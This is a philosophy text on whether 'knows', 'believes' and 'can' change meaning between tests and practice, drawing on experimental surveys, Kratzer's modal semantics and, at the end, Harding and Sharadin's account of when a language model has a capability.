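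Even a reliable effect in Pinillos's design would not support contextualism in particular. Peter needs a perfect paper, but the people answering questions about him have nothing at stake. If their answers reveal what knowing requires, subject-sensitive invariantism explains them at least as well as contextualism does. These surveys are also a weak test of what Mary would say at a real airport, because people who read about an imaginary cheque have no reason to worry about it.

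### Standards in tests and in practice

Even if contextualism is true, Smith and Mary may still use "knows" for the same type of thing. Smith's standard requires evidence that rules out a stop in Denver, and Mary's requires evidence that also rules out misprints and late changes, so anyone who meets hers also meets his. By either standard, Smith can know where the flight stops while he is asleep, we can ask how he knows, and he can forget it by next week. He also doesn't know that it stops in Chicago if it doesn't. These are the questions and inferences that Ryle used to identify types, and they are the same in both conversations. The standard can therefore change without the type changing, just as "tall" still describes the same kind of property when we turn from jockeys to philosophers.

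The standard for "knows" can differ between tests and practice. A tutor testing whether Mira can read a wiring diagram may say that she knows which circuit is dead once she has worked it out correctly from the diagram. On a job, the same tutor might say that she doesn't know until she has put a tester on the wires, since the diagram could be out of date. This case is like Cohen's, with a diagram in place of an itinerary, and contextualists and invariantists will each explain it as they explain his.

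A test can also have the higher standard. David Annis, who proposed an early contextualist theory of justification in 1978, held that people have to be able to answer the objections that others seriously raise, and that it matters who raises them. A candidate for a medical degree may have to answer objections from her examiners that no patient would think of. The standard depends on which doubts people take seriously, and they can take more doubts seriously in an examination than at work.

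None of this explains the disagreement about whether Mira knows *the rule*. Her evidence for the rule that the power must be off is just as good at the socket as it was in the exam. Her college taught her the rule, she can explain the reason for it, and she has no serious grounds to doubt it. She would count as knowing it even if the foreman applied a very strict version of Lewis's rule. His complaint is that she knew what to do, or should have known, and didn't do it, not that she failed to rule out some possibility.

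A contextualist could extend the theory so that requirements other than evidence also vary with context. Holguín (2021), in *Knowledge by Constraint*, begins with two students who memorised exam answers bought from a corrupt teaching assistant. He argues that such examples are evidence for contextualism and cast doubt on the usual assumption that knowing requires belief and justification. If he is right, "knows" might require less than belief during an exam and more than belief at a live socket. The airport case and the experiments on stakes don't support this extension, because they are about how much evidence someone needs. To apply it to Mira, we would first have to find out whether she believes the rule when she picks up the screwdriver.

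## Belief shown in answers and belief shown in action

Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a person can know something without believing it. His example is a student called Jean, who is sure that he doesn't know any English history. When someone quizzes him, he gives the right dates for several events, including the death of Queen Elizabeth I in 1603. He thinks he is guessing, but he gets them right because he once learned them. If Radford is right about Jean, Mira might know the safety rule whether or not she believes it.

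### Radford's argument

The argument's two premises are that Jean knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that he doesn't believe it. If both are true, knowledge doesn't require belief. One case is enough, because philosophers who say that knowledge entails belief mean that it always does.

Radford accepts the first premise because Jean remembers the date. Jean learned it, retained it, and isn't right by luck. Radford accepts the second because Jean has no confidence in his answer. If somebody told Jean that Elizabeth died in 1605, he would probably not object.

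Most critics denied that Jean knows the date. According to *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012), they usually reasoned that he can't know it because he doesn't believe it. That assumes that knowledge requires belief, which Radford denies, so they need another reason. One might be that we expect people who know a date to be able to tell others, and Jean is in no position to tell anyone when Elizabeth died. Radford could answer that Jean knows the date but doesn't know that he knows it.

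A few philosophers argued instead that Jean does believe it. L. Jonathan Cohen (not the Stewart Cohen of the airport case) suggested that we can judge belief by someone's behavior at the moment or over a longer time, and that Jean seems to lack the belief only by the first measure. David Armstrong thought Jean might have two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and one that she didn't. On this account, we notice the second and wrongly conclude that Jean lacks the first.

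Armstrong also thought the case was too unclear to test a theory with. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, reply that an unclear case can still be evidence. If one theory predicts that it will be unclear whether people like Jean believe what they know, and a rival predicts that it will be clear, the unclarity favours the first theory.

Radford suspected that philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned the standard definition of knowledge from too narrow a range of examples. If so, people who haven't studied philosophy should be more willing to agree with him.

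### The unconfident examinee

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In their version of Radford's case, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She decides she has to guess and writes "1603". Thirty people answered the question "Did Kate know that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603?" and another thirty answered the same question with "believe" in place of "know". The researchers did the same with four other stories.

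| Character | Situation | Said "knows" | Said "believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Writes the right date but feels that she is guessing | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie | Has just seen a film in which aliens come out of taps, and shouts when a friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet | Says that athletes are as capable as her other students, and has good evidence for it, but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
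| Ben | Has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Tim | Has plenty of evidence that his wife is having an affair, but insists that she isn't | 87% | 67% |

The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet. It was smaller for Ben, whose lapse is most like Mira's. People were evenly divided over whether he believed the bridge was closed.

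Nearly everyone said that a man who watched a tree fall in his garden believed that it had fallen. But when Kate wrote the wrong date, so that nobody could say she knew it, only 27% said that she believed it. These results suggest that people don't avoid "believes" just because "knows" is more informative, in the way that "all" is more informative than "some".

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the results by developing Ryle's contrast between capacity verbs and tendency verbs. Roughly, knowing something requires having the information available to guide what you do, and believing it requires using the information fairly consistently. Juliet has the information about her athletes but regularly fails to act on it, whereas Kate's failure lasts only a minute.

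Rose and Schaffer first confirmed the result more strictly by asking the same people both questions. Of 35 people, 18 said that Kate knew the date but didn't believe it. They then argued that most people had misunderstood which kind of belief was at issue. An *occurrent* belief is a thought someone is consciously endorsing. A *dispositional* belief is information available for them to endorse, such as your belief that 7 + 5 = 12 while you are asleep. Only dispositional belief could be necessary for knowledge, since we know far more than we are thinking about at any moment.

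Rose and Schaffer argue that Kate still has the dispositional belief, even though she doesn't endorse the date when asked for it in the exam. Something can prevent a disposition from showing without removing it. A carefully packed glass may survive a blow, but it is still fragile. In their view, Kate's panic keeps her belief from showing in the same way.

To test this, they repeated the question about belief with a note that Kate "still held the information in her mind even if she could not access it". Of 46 people, 61% now said she both knew and believed, and only 20% said she knew without believing. But the note comes close to telling people the answer, because the story already makes it fairly obvious that Kate still had the information. Joshua Knobe warned the researchers that people might be accepting the note as a definition of "believe", whatever they normally mean by the word.

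A second version avoids this problem. The researchers added another student, Dave, who had studied with Kate and slept through the exam. They asked whether Dave, while asleep, believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83% said he did. They then asked the original question about Kate, without the note. Of 53 people, 47% said she both knew and believed, and 19% said she knew without believing. Thinking about Dave first was apparently enough to change many people's understanding of the question.

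These results make the disagreement about Kate smaller than it looks. Both pairs of researchers think she has the information and that it guided what she wrote. Rose and Schaffer call having the information available "dispositional belief", while Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think having it available is enough for knowledge but maybe not for belief.

Rose and Schaffer also suspect that "believe" has two senses, one occurrent and one dispositional. If they are right, the word changes its logical type, because consciously endorsing a thought is an event, while having information available is a lasting condition. They add that their reply would work equally well if "believe" had a single neutral meaning that people fill out differently in different contexts. The event sense has little support from the verb, which is one of Vendler's state verbs. Even "For a moment she believed him" reports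 a state, though a brief one. People who deny that Kate believed the date may just be judging her by what she would have endorsed in that minute, as Cohen suggested, and the example of the sleeping student may prompt them to consider a longer period. The experiment therefore supports two readings of the question without requiring two senses of the word.

Juliet's case needs a different explanation, because nothing is temporarily blocking her. Rose and Schaffer suggest that people say she knows better because they want to blame her for her prejudice. When Rose and Schaffer asked the same people both questions about her, 62% said that she knew but did not believe. The figure fell to 28% for a story in which she is only absent-minded. In that story she thinks it is Saturday, but it is Wednesday, and she teaches her Wednesday class as usual. This story removes the prejudice, but it also has Juliet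 think something false and act on the truth, whereas the prejudiced Juliet says something true and acts against it. Either change could have affected the answers.

### Thin and thick belief

Panic can't explain every case of this kind. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (Murray, Sytsma and Livengood, 2013) includes a story about Karen, whose parents have taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. Her physics course teaches that the earth revolves around the sun, but she still holds that it doesn't. In the exam she marks "The earth revolves around the sun" as true and gets full marks. In the study, 46% of participants said that she knows that the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it.

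Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of belief. A person has a *thin* belief if they represent something as true and store it. A *thick* belief requires more, such as liking the fact that it is true, endorsing it emotionally, saying openly that it is true or promoting plans that make sense if it is. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people who say Karen doesn't believe what she knows are denying that she has a thick belief.

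The researchers divided 329 people into three groups. The first group read the original story, and only 11% said that Karen believes the earth revolves around the sun. The second group read an extra sentence in which she tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence from class, and 61% said that she believes it. The third group read the original story but was asked whether Karen thinks so "at least on some level". Here 66% said yes, and the share who said that she knows it without believing it fell from 37% to 12%. The researchers regard 12% as low, because 10–20% of people in earlier studies were willing to say that someone knows something false.

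The second group's answers are weak evidence that "believes" has two senses. When Karen tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, we have a new reason to think she has changed her mind, so we would expect more people to say that she believes it even if the word had only one sense.

The third group's answers are more interesting, but their question both replaced "believe" with "think" and added "at least on some level". In a follow-up with 64 people, the researchers added the same phrase to the question about knowledge, and 80% said that Karen knows, compared with 47% in the third group. The phrase therefore seems to make people more willing to say that someone knows something as well, so it may simply make it easier to say yes. As with Zwicky and Sadock's sweater, an added phrase isn't evidence that the word is ambiguous without it.

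Adding "at least on some level" doesn't make people accept just anything. In another study, a student called Sloan has never attended his astronomy class and picks the right answer at random. Only 28% of people said that he thinks it is right at least on some level. Buckwalter and colleagues also asked the same people both questions about Karen, and 52% said that on some level she thinks the earth revolves around the sun, while only 20% said that she believes it. This is good evidence that people distinguish between having taken something in and being convinced of it, but not that "believes" by itself has a sense for each, because the two questions used different words.

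Schwitzgebel (2013) wrote that even the critical replies to his study with Myers-Schulz could be read as making it problematic to say that knowledge requires belief. That seems a fair criticism, at least of treating the requirement as obvious. Defenders of the requirement now say that knowledge requires *dispositional* or *thin* belief, and neither is quite what many people mean when they answer a plain question about what someone believes.

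### When someone says one thing and does another

Unlike Kate, who gives the right answer without conviction, Mira states her rule with conviction and then acts against it. We need to know how people describe someone like her. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues asked about Don, a man with Capgras delusion, a rare condition in which patients say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. After a brain injury, Don tells everyone that his wife Katherine is an impostor. In one version of the story, he then refuses to eat or share a bed with her. In the other, he lives with her exactly as before.

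The researchers analysed answers from 5,554 people in 22 countries. When Don's conduct matched his words, 91% said that he believed Katherine was an impostor, and 80% said so when it didn't. In Iran and in one sample from Guangzhou in China, people were close to evenly divided about the second version, but there was no place where a clear majority denied that Don believed what he said. The researchers propose that people treat a sincere statement as settling what someone believes, and consider the person's other behaviour only if he has said nothing or may not be sincere.

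An earlier American study suggests that this ranking is too simple. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), Rose, Buckwalter and Turri varied how often Don said that his wife, Katherine, was an impostor, but in every version he went on living with her. People rated whether he believed it on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.54 when he said it every day and −0.76 when he said it only once. In the second case, people tended to say that he believed she was his wife. Perhaps they took the single remark for a passing confusion. But we usually judge whether a remark was sincere or a passing confusion partly by what the speaker does afterwards, so conduct matters even on the researchers' own account.

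Don's conduct may also be poor evidence of what he believes. The man the researchers based him on said of his father, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor." Someone who believes an impostor has replaced his father could still share a house with the impostor if he liked him and had nowhere else to go. Geach's point about Johnson in the rain applies here too.

The surveys measure how people use "believes", but people could use the word consistently and still be wrong about Don's mind. Philosophers have defended several accounts of what is true of people whose words and conduct conflict.

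On one account, such people believe what they say. Marley-Payne calls this view intellectualism in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, and argues against it. Its main attraction is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only the states behind speech and conscious thought can seem sophisticated enough to count. Juliet reached her opinion about athletes by checking her records, and she would use it if she had to write a report on admissions, but her patronising manner isn't based on evidence. Yet much intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on anything the person says or consciously thinks. If Tomas goes back to the fuse box because the lamp is still on, he is responding to evidence, even if he explains himself badly in an exam.

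Alternatively, people like Juliet may believe what they act on. We often judge belief by action when much is at stake, as with Ryle's skater on the thin ice. But people can act as if something were true without thinking that it is. Ben drives towards the closed bridge as if he believed it was open, but he is only following his usual route while he listens to music. If a passenger mentioned the bridge, he would turn round at once, and it would be strange to say that the passenger had changed Ben's mind about whether it was open.

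A person might also have both beliefs, as Armstrong suggested about Jean. In one of the American experiments, when the question used "thinks", the same people tended to agree both that Don thinks Katherine is an impostor and that he thinks she is his wife. When it used "believes", they agreed only with the first. People can hold contradictory beliefs, since they can fail to notice that two of their opinions conflict. It is less plausible that Juliet holds two opposite opinions about the same students, because she has already looked into the question and would reject one of them.

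Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't have to choose between what people say and what they do when we decide what they believe. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* starts from Ryle's idea that a belief is a disposition to do many different things. Someone who believes that athletes are as capable as other students will usually say so, rely on it in arguments, expect good work from them and not be surprised when they do it. Juliet does the first two but not the last two. Schwitzgebel calls this *in-between* belief, and thinks that the question of whether she believes it need not have a yes-or-no answer. Similarly, we might describe a man who gives away his time freely but never his money without having to decide whether he is truly generous.

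This account fits Juliet well, but the surveys don't support it as strongly as they seem to. An even split in people's answers may mean that the case is borderline. It may also mean that people understood the question differently, as many seem to have done with Kate, and that each half was quite sure of its answer. In one of the American experiments, people took about 11 seconds to decide whether a man believed that his boss was a spy, both when he had a delusional disorder and when he only had a passion for mystery novels. We might have expected them to take longer over the delusional man if they had found his case borderline.

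### States that resemble belief

In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) offers another way to avoid the choice. She begins with visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they would never have stepped onto it, but many tremble when they look down. She says they also have an *alief*, an automatic, habitual response that combines an impression (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and an urge to act (get off). Beliefs are supposed to change when the evidence does, but an alief may persist however much evidence the person has that the glass is strong.

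Jamie's shout at the tap fits this account well. Aliefs don't have to involve fear, either. Gendler describes borrowing money because she had left her wallet at home, then rummaging in her bag for the wallet to put the money in. She hadn't forgotten that it was missing, but reached for it out of habit. If Mira had opened hundreds of dead sockets during her training, she might have reached for the screwdriver out of habit too, even though she fully believed the rule.

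But alief can't explain all conduct that conflicts with what people say. Besides flinching or frowning at her athletes, Juliet decides how much to explain to them, interprets their questions and is surprised when one writes the best essay. Deciding and interpreting take time and thought, and surprise normally shows that someone expected something else. If we count all these responses as effects of an alief, it is unclear how an alief differs from a belief that Juliet would disown.

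*Acceptance* differs from belief in the opposite way, because it is deliberate. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman both developed this distinction around 1990. For example, a lawyer who thinks her client is probably guilty may adopt the premise that he is innocent for the purposes of the trial. She uses it to decide which witnesses to call, looks for other explanations of the fingerprints and tells the jury that someone else must have done it. But she still believes he is probably guilty, so she makes an excuse when he offers to look after her house while she is away.

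For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, which we can't simply decide to do. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise. The lawyer can adopt that policy because it is her job. Bratman emphasises that we accept things in a particular context and for practical reasons, while our beliefs don't change from one context to the next. Someone planning a building project may assume that every cost will be at the top of its estimated range so that she doesn't run out of money, but if asked to bet on the final bill, she would name a lower figure.

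The example of the lawyer shows that words and conduct can agree without revealing what someone believes. Throughout the trial, everything she says and does in court fits the premise that her client is innocent. To find out what she believes, we have to see what she does when she has no professional reason to rely on that premise.

Exams can provide such a reason too. Karen may tick "true" because she accepts, for the purposes of the physics exam, what the course has taught her. That would explain why so few people say that she believes it. Those who say that she knows it may mean only that she knows what physicists say, or what the right answer is. If so, the story isn't a counterexample to the view that knowledge requires belief, because what she knows isn't the same thing as what she fails to believe. Mira may also accept the rule in her exam answer without believing it. She might think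 that it is only for beginners and write it down because the college wants it. Her conduct at the socket wouldn't then conflict with what she believes. To find out, we would need to hear what she tells a friend about the rule after she has her certificate.

"Believes" keeps one meaning in these cases. The lawyer argues in court that her client is innocent, but she doesn't believe it, even in a special courtroom sense, and she would say so if a colleague asked her in private.

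### How much confidence belief requires

In *Belief is weak* (2016), John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that believing something, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires much less than being sure enough to assert it, though philosophers often write as if the two were the same. An electrician who isn't sure enough to assert "It's dead" can still say "I believe it's dead, but I'm not sure", whereas "It's dead, but I'm not sure that it is" sounds wrong.

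They also compare what happens when we negate these words. "I don't believe it's raining" normally conveys that the speaker believes it isn't. "I'm not certain that it's raining" doesn't convey that she is certain it isn't. "Think" and "likely" behave like "believe" here, and "know" behaves like "certain". Other words that behave like "believe" in this way are generally weak, which is some evidence that "believe" is weak too.

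If that is right, we should find it easier to say that someone believes something than that she knows it, but the surveys about Kate and Karen found the opposite. One explanation is that people answering questions about a character's beliefs often take "believe" to suggest more conviction than "think" does. In Kate's case, 77% said she thought Elizabeth died in 1603, about twice as many as said she believed it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect some people took "think" to mean "guess".

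Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, in *Evidence for multiple kinds of belief in theory of mind*, found further signs that people use "believes" and "thinks" differently. In one of their stories, Adam hears a rumour that his friend John stole money from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubts the rumour because of the evidence and would change his mind if the evidence changed, while others read that he doubts it out of loyalty and would resist evidence against John. When asked to complete a sentence about Adam's view that John didn't steal, participants chose "believes" over "thinks" more often in the loyalty version. In a second study, participants judged that a person who says "I believe" is more certain than one who says "I think", and less likely to give up the view when the evidence goes against it.

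The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that such differences in wording reflect *what* people believe, rather than the kind of attitude they have to it. That doesn't explain the result about Adam, since his opinion about John was the same in both versions. The difference also remained when the researchers controlled for how certain Adam seemed. But the result shows only that "believes" suits loyalty and faith a little better than "thinks" does, which can be true even if each verb has only one sense.

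The weakness of "believe" helps explain why people don't always act on what they believe. An electrician may believe that a wire is dead and still test it before touching it, because she isn't sure enough to risk her life. But this can't explain what Mira did. Even if she thought it only slightly more likely than not that a live socket is dangerous, that would be more than enough reason to walk to the fuse box.

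### Second senses and separate symptoms

A second sense of "believes" would be useful if someone could believe something in one sense but not the other, and no simpler account could explain why we say both that they believe it and that they don't. Kate's case doesn't meet this condition. If the date is still in her memory and will come back to her after the exam, panic has hidden one symptom of a state she is still in, as a pill can bring down a fever without curing the infection. Jamie's case doesn't meet it either, because she never stopped believing that water comes out of taps.

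Karen's case comes closest to establishing a second sense of "believes", because people do distinguish between having taken in what the course says and being convinced of it. But they mark this difference by adding a phrase or choosing another verb. A second sense would require them to use plain "believes" for someone who had only taken the information in, and very few did so for Karen.

Juliet is a harder case because the comparison with an infection assumes that one state underlies all the symptoms. A missing symptom can mislead us, but there is still a fact about whether the patient is ill. But "believes" might be a word for the symptoms themselves, which we use because they usually occur together. When only half of them occur, as with Juliet, there may be nothing further to find out, and Schwitzgebel's verdict would then be right. Neither account requires a second sense of "believes";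 they differ on what must be true of a person for the one sense to apply.

We can sometimes tell which kind of case this is by reminding the person of what she says she believes. Ben turns the car round as soon as a passenger reminds him that the bridge is closed, which suggests that he believed it all along but wasn't thinking about it. Juliet has read her department's study and checked her own records, but she still talks down to her athletes. Nobody has tried this with Mira yet. As she picks up the screwdriver, the foreman could ask her what she learned about sockets and see whether she puts it down.

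## What "can" says about a person or a trained model

If Mira puts the screwdriver down when the foreman reminds her of the rule, he will probably say that she can follow it. He may still tell the employer that she can't work safely on her own. He isn't contradicting himself, because he assumes a reminder only in the first statement. The standard account of "can" is about shifts like this one.

### In view of what?

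Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, defines the two words relative to a set of facts that the context supplies. Something must be so if it follows logically from those facts, and can be so if it is compatible with them. "Tomas can open the socket" may therefore be true in view of his skills and false in view of the site rules.

Kratzer argues that words like "must" don't need a separate sense for each kind of fact. A handout by the linguist Menéndez-Benito (2007) lists three of Kratzer's examples: "John must have been the murderer" is about the evidence, "John must go to jail" is about the law, and "John must sneeze" is about the state of his nose. Kratzer rejects the extra senses because speakers can name the relevant facts themselves. In "In view of the law, John must go to jail", the opening words supply the law, so "must" only has to mean that something follows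 from it. Since we need this neutral "must" anyway, we can use it in the shorter sentence too and let the conversation supply the law.

As with Zwicky and Sadock's white sweater, an added phrase can't settle by itself whether "can" has one meaning or several. But what someone can do may depend on rule books, timetables, doctors' orders and many other kinds of fact, and no dictionary could list a separate sense of "can" for each. Some philosophers still think that "can" is polysemous, partly because of its history (the Old English *cunnan* meant "know"). They could be right that it has a few broad senses, but context would still have to supply most of the meaning within each.

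Kratzer's simple definition fails when the facts include conflicting rules. Suppose one site rule requires the power to be off at noon and another requires it to be on. Everything follows logically from a contradiction, so under the definition the electricians must do everything at noon, including sing, and can do nothing. Kratzer repairs this in the second half of her article, roughly by considering parts of the rules that are consistent with one another. Claims about ability mostly avoid the problem, because the facts about a person's body and training can't contradict each other.

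David Lewis gave the best-known example of such a claim in 1976. He wrote that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has the right kind of larynx and nervous system. But he also wrote that he can't speak Finnish, because he never learned it. His speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not with a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training. Adding facts can only rule out possibilities, so it can turn "can" into "can't" but never the reverse.

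Lewis called "can" equivocal, but his explanation gives it one meaning, and which facts are relevant depends on the context. Similarly, in his later account of "knows", which possibilities count depends on the context. Lewis doesn't gain or lose an ability when people change the subject, just as Smith, the airline passenger, lost nothing when Mary mentioned misprints.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. It would be astonishing if a man woke up fluent one morning, but not contradictory. We can answer this by adding the general facts about how people acquire languages, which anyone who says "He can't, he never learned it" surely takes for granted. Garrett also points out that speaking Finnish is compatible with Trump's being President, so relative to that fact alone Lewis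 could speak it, which is absurd. In ordinary conversation, no one would consider that fact alone. But Garrett is right that not every compatibility amounts to an ability, even when the facts are relevant.

### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the *specific* ability to serve. An equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet lacks the specific ability but has the *general* ability, because she has the skill.

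If "can" works as Kratzer says, it doesn't need separate senses for general and specific ability. When we ask about general ability, we hold fixed the player's training and her body. When we ask about specific ability, we also hold fixed where she is and what she is carrying. French speakers often use *savoir* for a learned skill and *pouvoir* for what the circumstances allow, so a swimmer with a broken arm *sait nager* but *ne peut pas nager*. But "can", like "uncle", may just leave open a distinction that another language marks.

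This helps with the case of the pianist who loses both arms, which some philosophers use to separate knowing how from ability. She can still play in view of what she has learned, but not in view of her body. Mira's case is simpler because she had been trained to turn the power off and the switch was within reach. She had both the general and the specific ability to follow the rule when she opened the live socket, so a lack of ability doesn't explain what went wrong.

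### Kenny's cards

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability is not any kind of possibility. One of his examples is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. It was possible for him to hit it, since he did, but he doesn't have the ability to. Kenny's other example is a stronger objection to treating ability as possibility. Given a pack of cards face down, I can pick out on request a card that is either red or black, but I can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one.

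Suppose "I can do it" means that I do it in at least one situation compatible with the relevant facts. I can draw a card that is red or black, so there is a compatible situation in which I draw one. That card is either red or black. If it is red, then by this definition I can draw a red card, and if it is black, I can draw a black one. Either way, I can do one of the two things that Kenny says I can't do.

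I *can* draw a red card in the sense that I might, but I don't have the ability to draw one, because I have no control over the colour. Kenny's addition of "on request" doesn't account for this difference, since I might also be lucky on every request. A long run of lucky draws is compatible with all the facts about me and the pack, and it still wouldn't give me the ability.

In 1988 Mark Brown proposed a repair that keeps the idea of possibility. On his account, I can do something if an option open to me leads to success in every situation that might result from it, rather than if I succeed in just one possible situation. Suppose I draw a card from a full pack, which might result in any of 52 situations. The card is red or black in all 52, so I can draw a card that is red or black. It is red in only 26, so I can't draw a red card at will, and the same is true of black. Requiring success in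 every situation is too strict for most skills, since even good players sometimes miss, so some later versions require success in enough of the nearby situations.

Accounts that build in control in this way are often called *agentive*. They may imply that "can" has one sense for ability and another for remarks like "It can snow in April", where nobody controls anything. Alternatively, the word may always express possibility, with agents' options as one special case. Linguists and philosophers still disagree, and Matthew Mandelkern has recently questioned whether there is a separate sense that requires control. Either way, the distinction doesn't separate tests from practice, because neither an examiner nor a foreman is interested in lucky guesses.

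### What she would do if she tried

The traditional way to bring in control is the *conditional analysis*, which holds that someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. It gives the right results for the cards. If I tried to draw a red or black card, I would succeed, but it isn't true that I would draw a red card if I tried.

In Keith Lehrer's counterexample, a man is offered a bowl of small red sweets and has a pathological aversion to them. The conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true, but the aversion makes him incapable of choosing to, so he can't take one. In the opposite kind of case, a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses. She did try, so it's false that she would have sunk it if she had tried, but we still think she can sink putts like that.

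The golfer's case is easier to handle. One reply is that the analysis covers only specific ability, which she lacked on that stroke. Another is to count more than one stroke, as Romy Jaster does. In a simplified version of her view, someone can do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. A golfer who would sink 95 out of 100 such putts meets this standard, and the darts player doesn't.

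Counting more situations doesn't solve the problem of the sweets if the man intends to take one in all of them. Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan suggested in 2017 that someone can do a thing if some action is *practically available* to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. Reaching for a red sweet isn't practically available to Lehrer's man, so on their account he can't take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, and that Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan don't explain what makes the sweets available to us but not to him. This is a serious gap in a definition of ability, but the account may still correctly describe how our claims about ability are related.

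The *new dispositionalists* treat an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, by analogy with fragility. One advantage is that dispositions can survive interference, as a carefully packed glass is still fragile. But Vetter and Jaster conclude in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that the view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.

Mira would have turned off the power if she had tried. She failed because she didn't try. If she had forgotten the rule, that kept her from trying, as the aversion does for Lehrer's man, but a brief reminder from the foreman would have been enough to fix it. This is why the foreman can truly say that she could have followed the rule and still hesitate to let her work on a socket alone.

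### When "was able to" means "did"

"Yesterday Mira was able to open the jammed fuse box" implies that she opened it, but "At twenty, Mira was able to lift sixty kilos" doesn't imply that she ever lifted that much. The philosopher Irving Thalberg illustrated the difference with Brown, a poor marksman who fires hundreds of wild shots but once hits three bull's-eyes in a row. We can say that Brown was able to hit three bull's-eyes in a row that day, but not that he had the ability to.

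In the argument between Ryle and Quine about "exists", Ryle's side needed a case where what follows from a word differs even though the subject stays the same. This seems to be one. The same words, about the same man and the same feat, can report either an occurrence or a capacity, and only the first implies that he did it. This is the best linguistic evidence that a word for ability can change its logical type.

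Rajesh Bhatt showed in 1999, however, that in languages such as Greek and Hindi the difference depends on the *aspect* of the verb. Perfective aspect presents an event as a completed whole, and imperfective aspect presents something as ongoing or habitual. French works the same way. *Elle a pu ouvrir la boîte*, with the perfective, means that she was able to open the box and did, so it sounds contradictory to add that she didn't open it. *Elle pouvait ouvrir la boîte*, with the imperfective, means that she was able to open the box but leaves open whether she did. English uses "was able to" for both, which makes the phrase itself look ambiguous.

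Bhatt proposed that "was able to" roughly means "managed to", and that the capacity reading comes from the general or habitual meaning of the imperfective. A general statement can be true without instances. For example, "This machine crushes oranges" can be true of a machine that nobody has switched on yet.

Valentine Hacquard noticed that verbs of obligation behave in the same way. *Elle a dû prendre le train*, the perfective of "She had to take the train", normally implies that she took it. "Had to" doesn't mean "managed to", so the implication probably doesn't come from a special meaning of "able". In Hacquard's 2006 account, the French verb for "can" keeps the meaning that Kratzer gave it. The perfective places a completed event in the actual past, and "can" adds that, in some situation compatible with the facts, this event is her opening the box. If we assume that an event that counts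 as an opening in that situation also counts as one in the actual world, then she opened the box. The imperfective lets the event belong to merely possible situations, so we can't infer whether she opened it.

But Alda Mari and Fabienne Martin found French sentences in which the perfective doesn't imply success. A French speaker can say that a robot was able to iron shirts at one precise stage of its development, and then add that the engineers removed the function before anybody had tested it. Here the perfective seems to mark off the period when the robot had the ability. Bhatt and Hacquard also start from different basic meanings, so the details of the analysis are still unsettled.

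But none of these proposals needs two senses of the verb. The French verb is the same in both sentences, and whether the implication holds depends on the verb's form, as it also does with a verb of obligation. One sense combined with aspect therefore explains the sentences better, as it did for "The kettle was hot in three minutes". A whole sentence can report an event or a capacity without "able" changing its type. The difference still matters when reading about tests, because "The model was able to solve the problem" may report a single success. It doesn't follow that the model can solve problems of that kind, just as it doesn't follow that Brown is a good shot.

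### When a model counts as trying

Researchers who test a language model have to decide whether they are testing the bare model or a system. A *bare model* is the trained network itself, which assigns probabilities to the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. A *system* is a bare model together with the conversation loop, tools and memory through which it acts. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin ascribe capabilities to the bare model. They treat the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing among likely tokens and any filters on the output as *background conditions*, like the lighting in a room where someone is examining vases.

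On an adapted version of the conditional analysis, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a suitable range of tasks when it "tries". "Tries" is a convenient label here and doesn't require the model to want anything. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task.

In their example, a model asked "What is 23 + 34?" answers 57. To test whether the output is directed at addition, we change the question. The answer should change if we replace 23 with 24, because the sum is different, but stay the same if we replace "+" with "plus". If the prompt had also told the model to output 57 whatever the question was, the answer wouldn't change when we changed the numbers. If the prompt had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might have produced 57 by luck, and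 the answer would probably change when we changed only the wording. The answer 57 doesn't count as an attempt to add in either case. A model that gives consistently wrong sums can still count as trying to add, because an attempt needn't succeed.

The test is useful, but when the task is to translate a sentence, there is little to hold constant because almost any change to the sentence affects the answer. A test of outputs also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may sometimes have to examine what happens inside the model.

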